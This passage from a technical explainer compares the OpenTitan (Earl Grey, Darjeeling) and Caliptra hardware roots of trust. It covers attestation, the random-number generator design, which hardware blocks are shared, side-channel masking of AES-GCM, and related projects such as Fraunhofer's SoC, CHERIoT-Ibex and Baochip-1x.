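3. The processor's ROM loads the start-up firmware from flash, measures it again and deposits the fingerprint in Caliptra. Later stages do the same.
4. The operator requests a signed report from each root of trust and compares both with the expected values.

The second measurement can catch an attack that Earl Grey's misses. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the wires to the flash memory. The attacker's device supplies the correct firmware while Earl Grey is checking, then gives the processor an older version with a valid signature and a known bug. Earl Grey's report looks normal, but Caliptra's contains the older version's fingerprint because the processor measured the code it actually loaded.

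If the firmware in flash is corrupt, Earl Grey can keep the processor from starting while another component restores a good copy. Caliptra's Core has no such control over the motherboard.

### Where the two compete

So Earl Grey and Caliptra's Core are complementary, as the two projects are commonly described, but the description fits Darjeeling much less well. OpenTitan's developers derived Darjeeling from Earl Grey by removing input and output circuits that an integrated design doesn't need. They added mailboxes for exchanging messages between Darjeeling and the host chip, a controller that moves data between the two, and support for deriving identities for other parts of the chip. Caliptra offers most of the same functions. OpenTitan also lists the root of trust for an SoC as one of Darjeeling's uses, and that is Caliptra's role.

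Rivos, a developer of RISC-V server chips, chose Darjeeling for that place. In lowRISC's 2023 announcement of the design, Rivos co-founder Mark Hayter said the company needed an integrated root of trust for its SoCs. According to OpenTitan, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling.

At about the same time, Meta signed a definitive agreement to buy Rivos, according to a 3 October announcement by Latham & Watkins (2025), which advised Meta. Meta wanted Rivos for its in-house AI chips, so Darjeeling could end up in a very large fleet of servers, though Meta could also drop it for another design.

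A chip maker that sells to Google or Microsoft has good reason to choose Caliptra, since both companies helped write it and want the same reports from every supplier. Darjeeling suits a company that wants to adapt the design itself, needs stronger physical protection or already uses Earl Grey. Such a company can also buy integration help from lowRISC or zeroRISC.

A company could use both in one processor. Caliptra's passive mode allows for the host chip to have its own root of trust, which starts at the same time and sends Caliptra its measurements. Darjeeling could play that role and manage updates and recovery, while Caliptra supplies the report that cloud customers expect. Using both would take extra chip area and mean maintaining two sets of firmware, so it probably makes sense only where a customer insists on Caliptra.

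### Google's part in both

Google, which started OpenTitan, also co-founded Caliptra and holds one of its four votes. It has a use for both projects because it needs a root of trust for its own motherboards and laptops, and it also needs the processors and drives it buys from other companies to prove their identity in a consistent way.

The two projects also share people. Halfacree reported in *OpenTitan, the Open Source Hardware Root-of-Trust, is Shipping Now in Commercial Chromebooks* that Miguel Osorio co-wrote Google's announcement of the OpenTitan Chromebooks. The schedule that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for OCP's October summit listed a talk by Osorio and Andreas Kurth of lowRISC on testing Caliptra 2.2. lowRISC, Google and Microsoft developed those tests with the OCP community, so lowRISC, which is OpenTitan's steward, now helps improve a design that competes with Darjeeling.

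### Attesting AI chips

The same summit schedule included a panel on using Caliptra, together with protected areas inside processors, to attest AI workloads running across several companies' data centres. The panel dealt with trust between operators and customers, but governments could want similar evidence, which is one subject of Rizzo's policy work. A valid attestation report can show that a genuine chip started known firmware with debugging off, but it cannot by itself show where the chip is, how many other chips the owner has left undeclared, or what model the chip is training and on what data. Software above the firmware could add its own fingerprints to the report, but an inspector would still need to know what that software does.

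## Which OpenTitan parts does Caliptra reuse, and who else uses them?

Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's random-number generator, AES engine, SHA-3 engine and life cycle controller, and almost certainly its fuse controller. Caliptra's developers connected these blocks to different buses and added features. Caliptra's processor and most of the cryptography for its identity keys come from other sources. Outside Caliptra, Fraunhofer AISEC is building a chip around OpenTitan, and Microsoft has extended OpenTitan's Ibex processor.

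### From noise to random numbers

A root of trust needs unpredictable numbers to create keys and to disguise its calculations from attackers who measure its power use. Software alone cannot produce them, because a program that starts from the same state gives the same result, so chips measure physical noise. But raw noise may contain more ones than zeros, and a faulty circuit may get stuck on one value.

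OpenTitan uses two blocks to deal with this. ENTROPY_SRC, which OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification* describes, tests the raw bits and condenses them into short seeds. CSRNG (cryptographically secure random number generator) expands each seed into as many random bits as the chip needs. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, Caliptra 2.1 reuses the core code of both blocks and changes the interface. The process works as follows:

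1. **Noise.** The chip maker supplies the noise source, which is not part of the shared code. Caliptra expects about 50,000 samples a second. In the recommended configuration, four noise sources each contribute one bit to a sample.
2. **Health tests.** One test catches a source that repeats the same value for too long. Another counts the ones in a fixed window of bits and fails a source that produces far too many or too few. OpenTitan's block can also look for correlations between sources and between successive bits, but Caliptra focuses on the two tests that FIPS strictly requires.
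3. **Conditioning.** The block runs the tested bits through SHA-3, which condenses them into a 384-bit seed.
4. **Expansion.** Firmware tells CSRNG to load a seed, then requests random bits in blocks of 128 and reads them 32 bits at a time. Getting 512 bits takes 16 reads.

By default, OpenTitan condenses 2,048 raw bits into each 384-bit seed, which leaves a wide margin for poor noise. Even if each raw bit has only 0.375 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability), together they have 768, twice the length of the seed. The block uses as many raw bits per seed as its test window holds. Caliptra's recommended window is 4,096 bits, which doubles the margin, but collecting that many takes about 20 milliseconds.

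CHIPS Alliance also gives a formula for the counting test. With a window of 1,024 bits per source, the upper limit is

$$1 + \mathrm{critbinom}(1024,\ 2^{-0.5},\ 1 - 2^{-40})$$

The second number assumes half a bit of entropy per raw bit, which means the more common value turns up about 71% of the time. The third sets the false alarm rate for a source of that quality at about one in a trillion windows. The function critbinom, found in most spreadsheets, gives the highest count to expect under those assumptions. This upper limit is roughly 820 ones, and the matching lower limit is roughly 200. Half a bit is only an example, and chip makers have to measure their own noise source and set the limits to suit it.

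### What the new interface changes

OpenTitan's blocks communicate over TL-UL, a lightweight version of the TileLink bus, while Caliptra's Core uses AHB-Lite, a simple bus on which one processor controls many blocks. The change of bus doesn't affect how the generator makes random bits, but Caliptra also restricts how the generator outputs them.

In OpenTitan, a distribution network can carry random bits from CSRNG straight to other hardware blocks. Caliptra supports only CSRNG's software interface, so firmware has to collect the bits and pass them on. For example, firmware must give Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine a different starting value for every signature, which helps hide the key from power measurements. Reusing a value could weaken this protection, even though the signatures would still be valid.

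The whole random number generator is also optional. A chip maker that already has a suitable one can leave out OpenTitan's code, and Caliptra then requests random numbers from the surrounding chip. Hardware must answer these requests directly, because that chip's firmware could otherwise intercept them.

### The shared blocks compared

| Block in Caliptra | What it does | OpenTitan source | Adopted in | Main changes |
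|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy source | Tests noise and makes seeds | ENTROPY_SRC | Probably 1.0 | AHB-Lite interface |
| Random-number generator | Expands seeds into random bits | CSRNG | Probably 1.0 | AHB-Lite interface; firmware access only |
| AES engine | Encrypts and decrypts data | AES | Probably 2.0 | Bus adapter; access to Caliptra's key store; choice of byte order |
| SHA-3 engine | Computes fingerprints of data | KMAC | 2.1 | Hashing only; no side-channel requirement |
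| Life cycle controller | Controls what a chip allows at each stage of its life | LC_CTRL | 2.0 | Extra debug signals; a way to debug chips in the field |
| Fuse controller | Programs and reads permanent settings | Almost certainly OTP_CTRL | 2.0 | AXI interface; temporary lock on the chip maker's keys |

Some of the versions are inferred. The random-number generator probably arrived with Caliptra's first release, because CHIPS Alliance doesn't list it among the changes in 2.0 or 2.1, and lowRISC says it first contributed circuit designs to that release. The AES engine probably arrived with 2.0, because the changes in 2.1 include improvements to it.

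Caliptra keeps OpenTitan's bus interface on the AES engine and puts an adapter in front of it. Caliptra also adds registers that load keys from its key vault, a store whose contents firmware can use but cannot read.

Caliptra's SHA-3 engine comes from OpenTitan's KMAC block, which can combine a message with a secret key. Caliptra needs only the hashing, though its version still has the original's "kmac_done" interrupt. CHIPS Alliance sets no side-channel requirements for the engine, because either the messages are not secret or the protection would achieve nothing in the intended uses. By lowRISC's figures, side-channel protection cuts the block's speed by about 60%.

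CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes the life cycle controller as "reused from OpenTitan". A chip moves forward through testing, manufacturing and production, and most moves require a secret token. The controller turns debugging features on or off at each stage. Debugging a chip in production use requires permanently moving it to a special state for faulty returns.

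Caliptra adds a procedure for unlocking debug access. An engineer sets a pin on the chip, and Caliptra erases its device secrets. Caliptra then issues a random challenge, which the engineer's equipment signs with both a conventional and a post-quantum key. If the signatures are valid and the keys match a fingerprint stored in fuses, Caliptra grants the requested level of debug access. There are eight levels by default, and the chip maker decides what most of them unlock.

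The evidence that the fuse controller comes from OpenTitan is less direct. CHIPS Alliance calls it open source without naming its origin, but its registers use OpenTitan's name for the block, "otp_ctrl", and the specification refers readers to OpenTitan for details. Caliptra's version can lock the stored fingerprints of the chip maker's keys until the next cold start, so later firmware cannot alter them.

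Both controllers sit in the Subsystem, which uses AXI, a bus common in large chips. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists a TL-UL port for the original life cycle controller, so Caliptra needs an adapter between AXI and TL-UL. A mirror of the Subsystem's code repository, *caliptra ss*, has a folder called "axi2tlul", which probably contains the adapter. It is unclear who wrote it.

### What comes from elsewhere

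lowRISC says Caliptra uses OpenTitan's designs "extensively as the basis for blocks". That is fair for random numbers, fuses and life cycle control, but less so for device identity. The circuits that unscramble Caliptra's factory secret, derive keys from it and sign certificates mostly have other origins.

Caliptra unscrambles that secret with a separate AES engine, which CHIPS Alliance based on code from Secworks, a collection of open-source cryptographic circuits. The SHA-256 and SHA-512 engines also started from Secworks code. CHIPS Alliance names no OpenTitan source for the elliptic-curve engine, the key vault or HMAC, which derives new keys from old ones. Adams Bridge, the post-quantum engine, is also separate.

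The VeeR EL2 processor comes from CHIPS Alliance. Antmicro, an engineering company that maintains VeeR, also wrote the controller for I3C, the connection through which the Subsystem can receive firmware. In *Making VeeR EL2 Caliptra 2.0-ready*, a presentation for Antmicro, Gugala (2024) describes Caliptra's reuse of OpenTitan more modestly than lowRISC does, as "a number of OpenTitan peripheral cores". Caliptra's developers also used parts from smaller projects. CHIPS Alliance lists an independently written AHB-Lite bus and a controller from the PULP project for SPI, a common connection to flash memory.

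### A fix found before manufacture

AES-GCM is the clearest documented case of a security improvement passing between the projects. This mode encrypts data and computes a tag that reveals whether anyone has altered it. The AES engine in Earl Grey 1.0.0 lacks GHASH, the circuit that computes the tag, and OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification* suggests running that step in software on Ibex. OpenTitan has since added GCM to the hardware, and Caliptra uses the newer design.

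GHASH handles secret values, so its designers protected it with masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that the power used to process one share reveals nothing about the secret. However, signals arriving at slightly different times can briefly recombine the shares, which risks exposing the secret.

Engineers looked for such moments with Alma, a tool from Graz University of Technology that analyses a circuit's logic gates. They then made several small changes, such as blocking some signals until the circuit needs them and adding an idle clock cycle so that other signals can settle. The changes add about 160 gates' worth of area. The modified circuit passed Alma's check, and CHIPS Alliance integrated the changes into Caliptra.

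The engineers also tested the design by loading a branch of OpenTitan's code onto an FPGA and measuring the FPGA's power use. They compared encryptions using fixed secrets with those using random ones, since a consistent difference would mean that power use depended on the secrets. Differences were clear after 50,000 to 100,000 measurements with masking off, but with masking on, none appeared during the GHASH computation itself, even after one million measurements (ten million for some steps).

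Some differences remained where data enters or leaves GHASH. The engineers attributed them to non-secret values and to how an FPGA arranges its logic. This explanation is plausible, and further tests supported it, but only measurements on a manufactured chip could confirm it.

Much of the equipment was also linked to OpenTitan. The test software came from lowRISC, and the boards were from ChipWhisperer, a line of hardware-security tools whose maker lowRISC had acquired.

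This improvement came during development. There seems to be no published case of a flaw found in a released version of one project and then fixed in the other. But if any of the undisclosed Earl Grey bugs from the AI-assisted search described earlier is in a shared block, Caliptra may have it too.

### What does not come with the code

OpenTitan's permissive licence lets Caliptra copy its blocks, which are easy to separate from the original chip. The blocks follow common rules for registers, interrupts and alerts, and each has its own documentation and tests. OpenTitan also reuses blocks in this way to build new top levels such as Darjeeling.

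Earl Grey's test results do not fully apply to other designs that reuse its blocks. lowRISC's *Security IP* advertises that almost all of OpenTitan's security blocks have been verified in Earl Grey and are shipping in commercial devices, but those tests covered specific versions of the blocks, connected in a specific way. Caliptra's GCM hardware is newer than Earl Grey 1.0.0, so the chips in Chromebooks provide little evidence about it.

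Some protections also depend on the whole chip. OpenTitan's bus carries check bits from end to end, and a block raises an alert if they don't match the data. An adapter can generate valid check bits where data enters a reused block, but this doesn't detect any corruption by an attacker before that point. CHIPS Alliance listed a simpler check for the AXI bus as only a possible future addition to Caliptra 2.0.

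Certification doesn't transfer either, because evaluators assess a finished product. For a random-number generator, for example, a laboratory has to judge the noise source as well as the code that tests it, and two companies with identical code may have very different noise sources.

Bug fixes also do not reach Caliptra automatically. When OpenTitan corrects a block, Caliptra's developers have to notice the change, adapt it to their version and release an update. A chip maker then has to include the update in its next design. Early warning of flaws could help, but only OpenTitan's gold members can get it. Google is a gold member. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA probably are not, since they have no seats on OpenTitan's board, so they may learn of a flaw in a shared block later than Google does.

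### lowRISC's work on Caliptra

lowRISC engineers can reduce this risk because they work on both projects. lowRISC describes its help with Caliptra as expertise in security, block-level design, integration and verification. Someone who knows why OpenTitan's developers built a block in a certain way is more likely to notice when a change for Caliptra undermines it.

lowRISC sells this kind of engineering to other companies, so Caliptra's backers probably pay for it, but neither side has published a contract or a price. lowRISC also offers to help chip makers integrate individual OpenTitan blocks, on the grounds that security is "a system-wide issue". That is a sales pitch, but the bus and noise-source problems show that it is also true.

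lowRISC doesn't treat the copying as a loss. On its tenth anniversary, lowRISC noted that Caliptra had incorporated a considerable amount of OpenTitan's work and said, "We welcome this". Its stated reason was that sharing designs ultimately benefits all end users. It has a financial reason too, since each project that adopts an OpenTitan block is a potential customer for lowRISC's engineers.

### Fraunhofer's chip

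Fraunhofer AISEC, the German institute that attacked OpenTitan chips in its laboratory, is now developing a secure SoC with partners (Fraunhofer AISEC, 2026). The SoC, announced in June, combines OpenTitan with CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor that can run Linux. CVA6 would run the main software, and OpenTitan would presumably check that software at start-up. The SoC is intended for industry, critical infrastructure and cars.

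The institute's Linux-based operating system, GyroidOS, already runs on CVA6 cores in an FPGA, but a manufactured chip is still in development. The announcement doesn't specify which OpenTitan design the chip will contain or who is paying for it. Fraunhofer says the work contributes to Europe's "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on closed foreign technology. The project shares code with OpenTitan, and some expertise, since Fraunhofer is an OpenTitan testing partner.

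### CHERIoT-Ibex and COSMIC

Microsoft built CHERIoT-Ibex by adding CHERI's limits on memory pointers to Ibex, OpenTitan's processor. CHERIoT-Ibex is not itself a root of trust. lowRISC helped bring it up to production quality. UK Research and Innovation then funded Sunburst with public money, a lowRISC project that makes CHERIoT-Ibex available to developers of small devices. Earl Grey 2's optional CHERI support will probably draw on this work, which would bring the improvements to Ibex back into OpenTitan.

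COSMIC, a project by lowRISC and its partner Capabilities Limited, applies CHERI to larger processors. They are working on a secure enclave (an isolated area of a chip for sensitive work) that uses a CHERI version of CVA6. The UK government's science department and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, support the project, and a large multinational that lowRISC does not name will investigate two uses at its own expense.

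COSMIC and OpenTitan share lowRISC's staff and an interest in CHERI. They may also share code, since lowRISC would have little reason to design new encryption engines for the enclave. But lowRISC names only the processor in its description of COSMIC.

### Baochip-1x, a separate approach

Baochip-1x has similar aims to OpenTitan but a separate design. Its creator, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, began selling evaluation boards on 2 March (bunnie, 2026, *Our Campaign Has Launched!*). In *Baochip-1x*, Posch (2026) traces the design to Precursor, an earlier device by Huang for keeping secrets.

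Huang raised no venture capital. Bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* explains that the memory company Crossbar was already designing a security chip and wanted advice on making it more open. Huang agreed to help if the chip also included an open-source processor, VexRiscv, in unused space. Crossbar's version of the chip runs on a proprietary Arm processor, and Huang sells a version that runs on VexRiscv. OpenTitan, by contrast, had years of corporate backing.

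Like OpenTitan, Baochip-1x is only partly open. Huang publishes the circuits that compute on data, but the internal bus, part of the USB connection and the analogue circuits remain closed. Two features of Baochip-1x address gaps in OpenTitan. Its processor can give each program its own set of memory addresses, and Huang designed the chip to work with IRIS, a method for inspecting the silicon without destroying it, which could help an owner check that the chip matches the published design.

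OpenTitan's encryption hardware may be better protected than Crossbar's. A reader of Huang's blog examined the published code and argued that Crossbar's AES engine uses an old form of masking that researchers had shown by 2005 to be vulnerable. The reader recommended OpenTitan's approach. Huang, who had neither written nor reviewed the engine, found the criticism plausible and pointed to a separate countermeasure in software. Crossbar later published a response defending its design choices.

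Huang also argues that openness can make certification harder. As Huang understands the Common Criteria scheme, evaluators may score a flaw as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find. This would affect OpenTitan too, but its members can share certification documents and specialist help, while Huang is selling a few thousand chips largely alone.
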